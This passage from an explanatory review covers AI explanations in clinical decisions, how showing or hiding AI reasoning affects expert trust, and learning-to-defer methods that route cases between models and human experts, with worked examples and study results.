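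Some of the improvement probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the brief answer and 65% for the top diagnosis in the list. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the analysis included only cases where the formats were all right or all wrong, but it did in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The table is also based on few mistakes, because the step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four cases, and the formats didn't all fail on the same cases.

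The list of five diagnoses is the clearest reason for caution. Radiologists who saw it gave the model's wrong first choice in 80% of cases where the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so readers stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

The formats ranked similarly for general and specialised radiologists. But many people were in both groups, and the researchers scored specialists only on cases in their own field, so this doesn't show how two kinds of reader respond to the same explanation. Spitzer and colleagues also cite evidence that a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so a reader who can check that an argument is sound still can't tell whether the model used it.

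### Why hiding the reasons can be more persuasive

*Attribution and Persuasion* uses an economic model to explain why showing experts more of an AI's reasoning can make them less willing to follow its advice. In the model, experts readily accept that the AI noticed something they missed (an attention difference), but they accept a different weighting of the same facts (a comprehension difference) only if they think the AI's judgment is better than their own.

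In an invented example, a doctor thinks a patient is healthy, but the AI recommends treatment. In 30% of such disagreements, the AI has detected something the doctor missed, and the patient is ill in 80% of those cases. In the other 70%, the AI has only weighed the facts differently, and the patient is ill in 45% of those cases. The doctor treats anyone who is more likely than not to be ill.

If the AI's reasons are visible, the doctor follows its advice in the first group and rejects it in the second. If the reasons are hidden, the doctor can't tell the groups apart. The overall chance of illness is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 45% = 55.5%, so the doctor follows the advice every time. The paper calls this the averaging effect.

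More persuasion doesn't always lead to better decisions. The doctor in this example is right in 62.5% of the disagreements when the reasons are visible and 55.5% when they are hidden. But hiding them can improve accuracy if doctors also care about their reputations. Suppose a less skilled colleague faces the same disagreements, except that the patient is ill in 70% of the cases where the AI weighs the facts differently. The colleague should follow the AI, but when the reasons are visible, doing so would reveal that the AI has better judgment. A colleague who refuses in order to look skilled is right in only 30% of those cases.

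When the reasons are hidden, skilled doctors follow the AI too, so following it no longer makes anyone look unskilled. In cases where the AI weighs the facts differently, the less skilled doctor's accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, while the skilled doctor's falls from 55% to 45%. Whether patients benefit overall depends on the mix of skilled and less skilled doctors.

Two doctors can also disagree because they can't see the AI's reasons. A doctor who rarely misses anything might put the chance that the AI noticed something new at 10% instead of 30%. That doctor then puts the probability of illness at 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 45%, or 48.5%, and rejects advice that the first doctor accepts. If they could see that the AI had only weighed the facts differently, and both still put the chance of illness at 45%, they would both reject the advice.

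Hiding the AI's reasons may also help because an expert who can't inspect its evidence has more reason to order another test or ask a colleague, which can sometimes lead to a better decision.

These results are theoretical and assume that experts follow Bayes' rule. The main version of the theory also assumes that neither the expert nor the AI ever detects a feature that isn't there, although the paper reports that relaxing this assumption doesn't affect its results. The lung-nodule study partly fits the theory, since radiologists' trust fell when they could see the supposed reasons, but their decisions didn't change significantly. Hiding the reasons would also prevent anyone from noticing that a heatmap was centred on a tube.

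### Showing the case against a prediction

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, treat an explanation as an argument for a prediction and propose also showing an argument for the opposite prediction. If two models disagree about a case, the explanation of the second model's prediction is a *dissenting explanation* for the first model's prediction.

They tested this on 178 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews with the same predictions, of which 8 were wrong. Participants saw one of the following:

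- the prediction alone
- the prediction with the words that supported it highlighted
- the same, followed by another model's opposite prediction and its supporting words
- the prediction with the first model's evidence for both answers

People who saw a dissenting explanation agreed with the wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only the supporting one. They also agreed with wrong predictions less often than people who saw both sides of the evidence from a single model, so the benefit didn't come just from having more to read. Perhaps open disagreement from a second model signals doubt more clearly. A supporting explanation alone did not make people agree with wrong predictions more often than no explanation did, contrary to what the researchers expected.

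Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If people had followed the 8 wrong predictions 15 percentage points less often and the 12 right ones just as often, their accuracy would have risen by 6 points. Either the real gain was too small to detect or people also rejected more of the right predictions. Rejecting right predictions would matter more in ordinary use, where more of the predictions are right. The first model was right on 87% of reviews in general, but on only 60% of those in the study, because the researchers chose reviews on which the models disagreed.

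The two models disagreed on only about 10% of the reviews available for testing, so Reingold and colleagues also developed ways to create a model that disagrees on a particular case. One method adds the case to the training data with the opposite label. With a small training set of 320 reviews, this reversed the prediction 91% of the time, and the new model was still 84% accurate. But if a developer can produce a plausible objection to nearly any prediction, an objection is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong. A dissenting explanation is more informative when it comes from an independently trained model.

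The participants were not experts, and the study didn't measure whether they agreed with each other more or less. Two doctors who see an argument for each side might each choose the one that fits what they already believed, so dissenting explanations could increase disagreement between them.

### Testing an explanation before use

An organisation can test an explanation on its own experts before adopting it:

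1. Ask several experts, separately, what the explanation means. Use questions that the developer can answer by running the model, such as "Would the probability fall if the tube were not there?" Include a question about a likely misreading, such as whether a feature's weight predicts the effect of treatment.

2. Measure the spread of the answers as well as the average. In the lung-nodule study, the tutorials raised radiologists' average score on 11 questions about the AI from 5.7 to 8.6, but the standard deviation hardly changed, from 2.0 to 1.9. The radiologists knew more but still differed from each other about as much as before. If experts split on a question, revise the explanation or its instructions and try again with new people.

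3. Compare decisions with and without the explanation, keeping the prediction the same. Assign the two conditions at random, and report cases where the model is right separately from cases where it is wrong. A random sample may contain too few errors, so the test may need extra ones, but experts who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

4. Show some experts a deliberately uninformative explanation, such as a heatmap from a different patient. Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no real content still increased trust. If a meaningless heatmap persuades people as well as the real one, they aren't using what it shows.

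5. Calculate agreement between the experts in each condition. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that compared clinicians' agreement before and after AI assistance, and one that used four duplicate cases to check how attentive its participants were.

The results for right and wrong predictions then need to be combined in the proportions that the organisation expects in practice. For a yes-or-no decision:

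change in accuracy = a × (increase in following right advice) − (1 − a) × (increase in following wrong advice)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an explanation makes experts follow right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 15 points more often. If the model is right in 90% of cases, the experts' accuracy rises by 3 points. If it is right in 60%, their accuracy falls by 3 points. The result can also differ between groups of experts. If specialists still follow right advice 5 points more often but wrong advice only 2 points more often, the explanation improves their accuracy by 2.2 points even when the model is right in only 60% of cases. When one kind of error is much more harmful than the other, the calculation should also weight each error by the harm it does.

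## Learning to defer: choosing which expert gets a case

In most hospitals and courts, a case goes to whoever is on duty. If the experts have different strengths, an organisation might do better by choosing who gets each case and leaving some cases to the model. *Learning to defer* means training a system to make that choice. Older systems could only abstain when unsure, with a fixed penalty that did not depend on how well the next person would handle the case. According to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023), Madras and colleagues changed this in 2018 by including the human expert's decision in the penalty.

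The system consists of a classifier, which gives a probability for each possible answer, and several experts. For each case, it either gives the classifier's answer or passes the case to one particular expert, whose answer is final. To train it, developers need past cases with the correct answers and, in the standard version, every expert's answer to every case. Such complete sets of expert answers are hard to collect. In one set of microscope images of mouse bone, only eight of the 79 professional annotators labelled every image.

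### The best choice for a single case

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, give the rule that produces the fewest errors:

1. Find the expert who is most likely to be right on this case.
2. If that probability is at least as high as the classifier's highest class probability, send the case to that expert.
3. Otherwise, use the classifier's answer.

In an invented example, the classifier's most likely diagnosis has a probability of 0.70, and experts 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.65, 0.82 and 0.74 of being right. Expert 2 gets the case. If expert 2 is away, it goes to expert 3. If both are away, the system uses the classifier's answer, because expert 1's probability of 0.65 is lower than the classifier's 0.70.

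These probabilities describe how often each expert is right on cases like this one, so Expert 1 may be the worst choice for this case despite having the best overall record of the three.

The rule ignores the expert's time and treats all errors as equally bad. If one consultation counts as 0.15 of an error, the expert has to be at least 15 percentage points more accurate than the classifier, so expert 2's lead of 12 points is no longer enough. If a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, the system should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which could be an expert who makes more errors than a colleague but misses fewer diseases.

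### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn from past cases. The goal is to minimise the number of wrong final answers. Training adjusts a model's settings in small steps, each in the direction that improves the result. The error count is a poor guide to that direction because a small step usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same until a decision flips, then jumps. Developers therefore train with a surrogate loss, a substitute measure that changes smoothly.

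The standard version gives each class and each expert a score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The option with the largest share wins. For each training case:

loss = −log(share of the correct class) − sum of log(share of expert j) over all experts who were right

Suppose the correct class has a share of 0.40, the wrong class 0.10, expert 1 0.30 and expert 2 0.20. If expert 1 was right and expert 2 was wrong, the loss is −log 0.40 − log 0.30, or 2.12. Moving 0.10 of the share from expert 2 to expert 1 lowers the loss to 1.83. Over many cases, an expert's share grows on the kinds of case they tend to get right.

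Mao and colleagues derive this loss from the error count. When the only cost is a wrong answer, the system's error on a case (1 if the final answer is wrong, 0 if it is right) equals:

[choice is not the correct class] + sum of [choice is not expert j] over the experts who were right − number of experts who were right

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. If three experts were right and the system chose one of them, the total is 1 + 2 − 3, or 0. If it chose an expert who was wrong, the total is 1 + 3 − 3, or 1. The last term doesn't depend on the system's choice, so it can be left out during training. The other terms are ordinary classification errors, and replacing each one with −log(share) gives the standard loss.

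This loss is *consistent*, which means that minimising it gives the optimal rule if the data are unlimited and the model can represent any rule. Real systems have limited data and models that can represent only some rules. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that earlier losses for several experts can miss a perfect rule even when the model can represent one, and they derive new losses that avoid this under mild conditions.

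### How extra experts can make the system worse

Adding an expert can't harm the best possible system, which could simply ignore the newcomer. Liu and colleagues found that systems trained with the standard loss do get worse. The reason is that the classes and the experts compete for the same total. Several experts can be right about the same case, so their accuracies can add up to far more than 1, and the loss scales everything down to fit:

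learned share of a class = class probability / (1 + sum of the experts' accuracies)

Take a case where the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and every expert has an accuracy of 0.8.

| Experts | Share of the likelier class | Share of the runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

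The more likely class always ranks higher, so unlimited data would still reveal the right answer. With limited data, noise can easily hide a small gap, and the classifier starts choosing the wrong class. This failure to learn a pattern that is present in the data is called *underfitting*. Researchers had already seen it in systems with one expert, but only when deferring carried an extra penalty.

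Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with simulated dog experts. Each expert was 88% accurate on five breeds and 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed at random on everything else. No two experts shared a speciality, so each additional expert brought useful knowledge, but the system's error rate rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with 20. The system deferred only about 11% of the images with both 4 and 20 experts, and the classifier's own accuracy fell as experts were added.

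### Crediting one expert at a time

The proposed fix is PiCCE ("Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"). For each training case, it credits only the correct expert to whom the model currently gives the largest share. If experts 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and only experts 1 and 3 were right, the loss includes expert 3 and leaves out the other two. If no expert was right, the loss includes only the correct class.

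The surrogate was used to make the loss smooth. Picking the expert with the largest share, right or wrong, would be simpler, but the loss would then jump whenever a wrong expert's share overtook a right one's.

PiCCE replaces the sum of the experts' accuracies in the formula with the probability that at least one expert is right. This probability can't exceed 1, so the gap of 0.30 in the example never falls below 0.15, however many experts join.

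The table shows the percentage of wrong final answers with the fewest and the most experts tested. "One-versus-all" is a variant that scores each class and expert separately instead of dividing a fixed total among them.

| Data and type of loss | Number of experts | Standard loss | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, shares | 4 → 20 | 42.7 → 48.0 | 42.1 → 41.3 |
| ImageNet, one-versus-all | 4 → 20 | 45.8 → 66.6 | 42.4 → 42.3 |
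| Mouse bone, shares | 2 → 8 | 15.2 → 16.7 | 15.2 → 13.4 |
| Mouse bone, one-versus-all | 2 → 8 | 14.9 → 16.7 | 14.1 → 13.0 |
| Colon tissue, shares | 2 → 8 | 1.3 → 3.4 | 1.2 → 2.0 |
| Colon tissue, one-versus-all | 2 → 8 | 1.5 → 2.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

The mouse bone results are the most convincing because all eight experts are real people. In those results, adding experts improved performance with PiCCE but reduced it without PiCCE. On the colon tissue images, the version with shares still got worse as experts were added, though more slowly. Each figure is an average of three training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

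Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE leads to the optimal rule if the most accurate expert also adds the most to the chance that at least one expert in the group is right. This condition could fail if colleagues also get right nearly all the cases that the most accurate expert does. PiCCE may still work then, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The PiCCE paper compares its method only with others that train the classifier and the deferral rule together. A developer can also train the classifier first, freeze it, and then train only the deferral rule. Adding experts then can't make the classifier worse, although the rule still has to learn which expert to choose. A hospital that buys its AI will usually have to work this way.

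### A router for glaucoma screening

*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a system of this kind for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A frozen classifier classifies a photograph of the back of the eye, and a separate router determines whether to defer and to whom. The router uses the classifier's output and confidence, the quality of the photograph, and how much it differs from the training images. It also uses the size of the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve head that glaucoma enlarges. If the cup looks diseased but the classifier labels the eye healthy, the conflict is a reason to ask a person.

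The router can choose only among experts who are available for that image. Its training penalises missed disease, false alarms and the use of experts' time. It also discourages deferring too many cases or sending most of them to the same person.

On 899 test images from China, India and Singapore, the classifier alone was 75.5% accurate. Adding the router, which deferred 43.7% of the images, raised accuracy to 96.0%. All of this gain came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that these fell from 211 to 21, while missed cases of glaucoma rose from 9 to 15 out of 133. The extra misses matter to a screening programme whose priority is finding disease. But ignoring the cost of the experts' time, a miss would have to be more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm for the classifier alone to be the better choice.

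Most of the expert diagnoses used in this test were not made by experts. The Indian dataset, CHAKSU, contains diagnoses by five ophthalmologists. For the Chinese dataset, experts outlined the optic disc and cup, and Zhan generated their diagnoses from those outlines. The Singaporean dataset has no individual expert diagnoses of its own, yet the router deferred 80% of its images.

CHAKSU is therefore the best test. Accuracy there rose from 73.2% to 95.8%. False alarms fell from 86 to 6, but misses rose from 4 to 8 out of 51. An older method, which adds a deferral rule to an already trained classifier, was slightly less accurate (94.9%) but had a slightly lower total cost per image (0.175 versus 0.188).

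Zhan also retrained the router without the two penalties that spread work between experts. The busiest expert's share of the deferred work rose from 37% to 49%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that a router can avoid overloading the best reader without losing much accuracy. Choosing the right expert may also have mattered less in this test than knowing when to ask one. Another version, trained only to reduce diagnostic errors and not to save experts' time, deferred 96% of the images and was slightly less accurate than the full version.

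### Experts the system has never seen

A system trained to route cases among five ophthalmologists has no data on a sixth who joins later. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, train a system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small sample of that person's past decisions. They suggest that a new radiologist could provide this sample by reading a few old cases with known answers before starting a shift.

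A neural network summarises these decisions, and the system uses the summary and the new case to decide whether to defer. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so a generally weak expert can still receive the kind of case they handle well.

In a simulation, the classifier could do no better than guess on one group of cases, and the available expert was right either 1% or 95% of the time. A system that had learned only about the average expert made the same choices for both experts. A system that adapted to the available expert never deferred to the bad one and sent the good one every case in the difficult group.

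Tailor and colleagues also tested the method on everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, again with simulated experts. Each expert was always right on certain classes and had a fixed chance of being right on the rest. The adaptive system's advantage grew as the experts' abilities became more different. When the system had no past decisions from an expert, one version left nearly 99% of cases to the classifier, which is a sensible default when the classifier is reliable.

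The samples contained 50 past decisions for photographs and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. This is enough to recognise an expert who is perfect on one type of lesion and poor on the others, but detecting subtler differences takes much more data. If 20 of an expert's past decisions concern the relevant type of lesion and 80% of them are right, the standard error of that 80% is about 9 percentage points. For the gap between the experts at 0.82 and 0.74 in the earlier example to equal two standard errors, each would need to read about 210 cases of that type.

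### Experts who change over time

An expert's accuracy can also change during a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists may have become more cautious rather than less skilled. The paper also reports that nine online annotators passed a dataset's attention checks but became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions.

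The optimal rule stays the same, except that it uses each expert's accuracy at that moment. If expert 2's accuracy in the earlier example falls from 0.82 to 0.68 by late afternoon, the case should go to expert 3.

Mou and colleagues developed two ways to follow such changes in a single expert. One learns a separate deferral rule for each point in a session, such as the tenth case or the fiftieth. It needs no feedback during the session, but it can't adjust if the expert's performance is unusual that day. The other uses a network with a memory, which takes into account whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, both outperformed a standard system that ignores time. The experts were simulated, although in the photograph test their accuracy rose and fell as real annotators' accuracy had.

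The system with a memory needs quick feedback on whether the expert was right. An annotation company can mix in questions with known answers, but a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy, which is too late to respond to a radiologist's fatigue on a given afternoon. The system also learns only from the cases it defers, so if it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it can't detect when they have recovered.

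One solution is to choose at random now and then. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a system that keeps learning while experts come and go and their skills change. The system gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was right, not on what the other experts would have said. Under certain assumptions, its average extra loss per case, compared with the best fixed strategy, shrinks towards zero. Progress may be slow, because halving the guaranteed limit on that loss takes eight times as many cases.

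In a test on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts, the system acted at random half the time for the first 400 articles and still did so 10% of the time at the 10,000th. When acting at random, it could ask any available expert or assign any of the four labels. This is harmless when sorting news but unacceptable when diagnosing patients. A hospital would have to limit the random choices to experts who are all competent to take the case, or train the system on past cases, where its choices can't affect patients.

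### What simulated experts leave out

Researchers often use simulated experts because few datasets contain many people's answers to the same cases. Simulation also lets them vary one thing at a time, which is how Liu and colleagues showed that adding knowledge made a system worse. But simulated experts tend to have sharply defined specialities, which make routing easy. A simulated expert may be perfect on one class and very poor on the next, while two radiologists with similar training may differ in accuracy by only a few points on every class.

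Real experts also tend to struggle with the same cases. Six of the eight pathologists in the colon tissue test were simulated, and the simulation generated each one's answers independently. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 99.2% of the time. If they all err on the same cases, that figure is only 80%, and no router can do better by choosing among them.

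The three real pathologists who labelled the colon images differed widely in skill, with accuracies of 87%, 91% and 99%. Liu and colleagues left out the most accurate one, which made the test more demanding. But a hospital with a pathologist that accurate would have little need for a router, except to keep that person from being overwhelmed. Bail judges also differed widely in skill, but identifying the skilled ones took years of cases.

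### When the correct label is a vote

Liu and colleagues don't explain who set the labels, so a pathologist who matches them 99% of the time may be exceptionally good or may have helped to decide them. A router learns each expert's accuracy from the labels, so if the correct label is the majority's answer, any expert who disagrees with the majority counts as wrong.

In an invented example, five readers look at 100 patients who all have a disease with subtle signs. A specialist detects it in 90 of them, and four generalists each detect it in 30. Their errors are independent, and the label is the majority vote.

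| Reader | True accuracy | Expected accuracy against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 41% |
| Each generalist | 30% | 75% |

A router trained on these labels would send such patients to a generalist. Testing it on labels made the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test would count the missed diseases as correct answers. Training on more data labeled this way would only reinforce the error.

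Excluding each reader's own vote from the label used to score them doesn't solve this, because most of the other votes still come from generalists. Where possible, developers should train and test on outcomes such as biopsy results. Otherwise, they can retrain the router on labels from a panel of specialists and check whether the same experts still receive the same kinds of cases.

### When disagreement is useful for routing

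Routing works when experts have different and consistent strengths. For example, two radiologists might each be 80% accurate overall in a hospital where half the cases are fractures and half are lung disease. One is 95% accurate on fractures and 65% on lung disease, and the other is the reverse. Sending fractures to the first and lung disease to the second raises accuracy from 80% to 95%.

Now suppose that both radiologists are 80% accurate on both kinds of case, and their errors are momentary lapses. Routing cases between them doesn't improve accuracy, because nothing about a case predicts who will get it wrong. Yet if errors are independent and the questions are yes-or-no, these radiologists disagree on 32% of cases, which is close to the 37% for the radiologists with different strengths. A hospital therefore can't use an agreement coefficient to decide whether to build a router. It needs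 to test whether each expert's strengths in one set of cases predict their strengths in another.

For random lapses, a second or third opinion is more useful. A majority vote of three such radiologists will be right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent.

Experts can also disagree because of their values, and then the costs used to train the router determine who gets the case. Suppose two ophthalmologists both put a patient's chance of glaucoma at 30%, but one refers patients above 20% and the other only above 50%. Zhan's published costs imply that a miss counts as 2 and a false alarm as 1.5, which gives a referral threshold of 43%. A router trained with those costs would send this patient to the ophthalmologist who wouldn't refer them. If a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold would be 9%, and the patient would go to the ophthalmologist who would.

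Neither ophthalmologist is better at recognising glaucoma, so the router would only apply the developer's weighting of missed cases against false alarms. A clinic that has settled on a threshold can instead ask whichever ophthalmologist is free for the probability of glaucoma and apply the threshold to that.

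## Learning to defer: choosing what the expert is shown

Seeing a model's output changes many experts' answers, and it can make one expert more accurate and another less accurate. The routers described so far don't account for this effect and treat an expert's accuracy on a case as fixed. Developers usually make the same assumption when they test deferral. They collect answers from experts who worked alone, then calculate how the team would have done if the system had passed certain cases to those experts.

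In an invented example, each error costs 1 and showing the output costs 0.02, mainly in the expert's time.

| | Error rate alone | Error rate with the output | Total cost with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Expert 2 | 15% | 18% | 0.20 |

The best choice is to show the output to expert 1, which gives a loss of 0.12. A router based only on how the experts perform without the output would pick expert 2. If the hospital uses that router and shows the output to every expert, expert 2 will make 180 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 100 for expert 1.

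### Choosing the expert and the advice together

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) gives a general rule for choosing what an expert is shown. "Advice" here means any extra information an expert could receive, such as a model's output or a further report on the case.

1. For each expert, add the expected error with each kind of advice to the cost of that advice. Include the option of no advice, which costs nothing.
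2. Keep each expert's cheapest option and add the cost of consulting that expert.
3. Choose the expert with the lowest total.

Advice is worth buying for an expert only if it reduces their expected error by more than it costs. In the example, the AI output reduces expert 1's error by 0.10 and costs 0.02, but expert 2 would do better without it even if it were free.

As with ordinary deferral, training needs a surrogate loss. A natural choice is to multiply a smooth loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the advice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that minimizing this product can select the wrong expert even with unlimited data. Suppose expert 1 has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has a loss of 0.20 either way. The right choice is expert 1 without advice.

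With exponential losses, training puts one weight on the cost without advice and another on the cost with it. The two weights always multiply to 1, and training looks for the pair that gives the smallest total. For expert 1, the best weights are 3 and 1/3:

0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.60

For expert 2, both weights are 1 and the total is 0.40, so the router picks expert 2. Half of expert 1's total comes from an option the system would never use. The method fails here, but in the opening example it gives totals of 0.31 and 0.35, which favour the right expert.

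Treating every pair of expert and advice as a single option avoids this error, but it makes poor use of incomplete data. Montreuil and colleagues instead use one expert, working without advice, as a reference. They estimate how often each pair errs when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference errs on 20% of cases, the pair's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, which is 20%. The reference's answer is available for every past case, so even cases with missing advice improve the estimate.

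In their experiments, the "experts" were all computer models. Three language models checked factual claims, with the option of buying passages from a search. A logistic regression, a boosted decision tree and a small neural network looked for payment fraud, with the option of buying details such as the customer's device. When training included all the advice, the new method had the lowest average cost at every price tested, but the margins were small, such as 0.576 against 0.584 for claims and 0.253 against 0.258 for fraud. The researchers chose some settings using the same data they used to measure the results, which can make the results look slightly better than they would be on new cases.

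These experiments don't show whether anyone could collect enough data to apply the rule to people. Researchers can test a model on the same question with each kind of advice in turn, and one answer doesn't affect the next, but a radiologist who has seen an output can't choose to forget it.

### Treating the display as a choice

In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) call people "impressionable" when their answers depend on how a system presents its advice. In their framework, the AI predicts first. The system then chooses whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's.

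Combining a model's answer with an expert's can be more accurate than handing the case to the expert, because a handover discards the model's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example where a model and an expert each use a different fact and are each right half the time. Passing cases from one to the other leaves accuracy at 50%, but a predictor that uses both facts does better.

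Gao and colleagues' framework learns from past cases to predict the final answer and the true one under each option, without needing a psychological theory of how people respond. An automated check looks for a rule and a cost for which the predicted losses differ too much from the real ones, and training corrects the predictions until the check finds none. If a specialist's time becomes more expensive, the hospital can enter the new cost and recalculate the best options without retraining. This works only while people keep responding to the displays as they did before.

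Gao and colleagues tested this on recorded assessments by 159 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. The options were the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist shown the AI's probability. The score is 1 minus the distance between the final probability and the panel's yes-or-no answer, so higher is better. These are the results when asking a radiologist costs nothing.

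| Finding | AI alone | Radiologist with AI | Option chosen for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Abnormality of the heart and central chest | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 |

The researchers compared the framework with the single option that had done best in training, the radiologist with AI, and found an average gain of 0.025. A simple rule of using the AI alone for the heart and central chest, and a radiologist with AI for airspace opacity, would have achieved half of that gain. With a penalty of 0.05 for asking a radiologist, the simple rule scores slightly higher than the framework on airspace opacity (0.721 against 0.716) and ties on the other finding. (The comparisons with the simple rule use the published scores but are not among the paper's results, and they favour the rule because it was chosen with hindsight.) At penalties of 0.10 and above, the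 framework used the AI alone for every film. The test set contained only 65 X-rays.

The system in the radiology test also had no information about which radiologist was using it, although the theory allows for several experts. It chose what to display based on the image, the AI's probability and the type of finding, so the test doesn't show whether different displays for different radiologists would help.

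### Telling people that the model has deferred

Designers of a deferral system also have to decide whether to tell people that the model deferred and whether to show them its uncertain prediction. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both choices on 198 people recruited online. Each person looked at 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and judged whether an animal was present. The system would have deferred on all of these photographs, which were selected so that the AI was right on half of them. For each person, 20 photographs came with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with its prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither.

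People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither message and 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder, but the study didn't measure effort.

Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with seeing neither message, seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the AI was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI on the images it got right, so its correct predictions could help less.

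If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only when the AI was right on more than 63% of the deferred images. Across the full test set, it was right on 57.7% of the images it deferred. A deferral system hands over the cases on which its predictions are least reliable, so other systems could easily have the same problem.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results will hold for other tasks or for experts. They gave the same test to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images. Both did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the messages affected them somewhat differently.

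Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a drawback to deferral messages in medicine. They asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For one group of clinicians, the system hid the scores that were likely to mislead and showed "the model defers to you" instead. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers included some correct scores among those hidden, about 11% of the total hidden. The table covers only the conditions with these unreliable scores.

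| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The unreliable scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. When the AI showed no score for a disease, clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing score didn't mean this. The scores that remained visible may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Neither could have happened to Bondi and colleagues' participants, who had only one question to answer about each image.

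The message also seemed to affect some clinicians much more than others. Those who had never used AI in their practice missed needed treatments 13 percentage points more often than they did without AI, compared with 2 points for those who had used it. This comparison is exploratory, and the clinicians who had used AI were also more likely to be older, male and physicians. Still, two clinicians may draw different conclusions from the same message, so a router can't assume that an expert will decide as they would without AI.

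### When the deferred cases are mostly alike

The mix of cases a router sends also affects experts. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 images of galaxies, all passed on by a deferral system, as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each type, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 10%.

People did worse on whichever type was more common in their group. On smooth galaxies, they were 72% accurate with the balanced mix but 62% when 90% of the images were smooth. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two. All the groups saw images from the same pools, so harder images are unlikely to explain the difference.

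This is the opposite of the better-known prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, tend to miss it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the participants were like students who begin to doubt themselves after answering "C" several times in a row. Participants in the unbalanced groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones. The researchers call this evidence tentative. The participants never learned whether they were right and had no reason to expect an uneven mix. A radiologist who knows how rare a disease is might react differently.

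Real deferral systems change the mix of cases the expert sees. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods on chest X-rays, using a dataset in which about 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the methods deferred 10% of all films, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the films in that class. If the class was equally rare among the test films, it would make up 12% to 15% of the deferred ones. A radiologist who kept using a prior of 3% would then underestimate the probability of disease on these films. Pesenti and colleagues recommend warning people that the mix of deferred cases may be uneven. Telling them the approximate proportions would be more useful, since that would give them a suitable prior.

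### Recommendations for people who comply only when unsure

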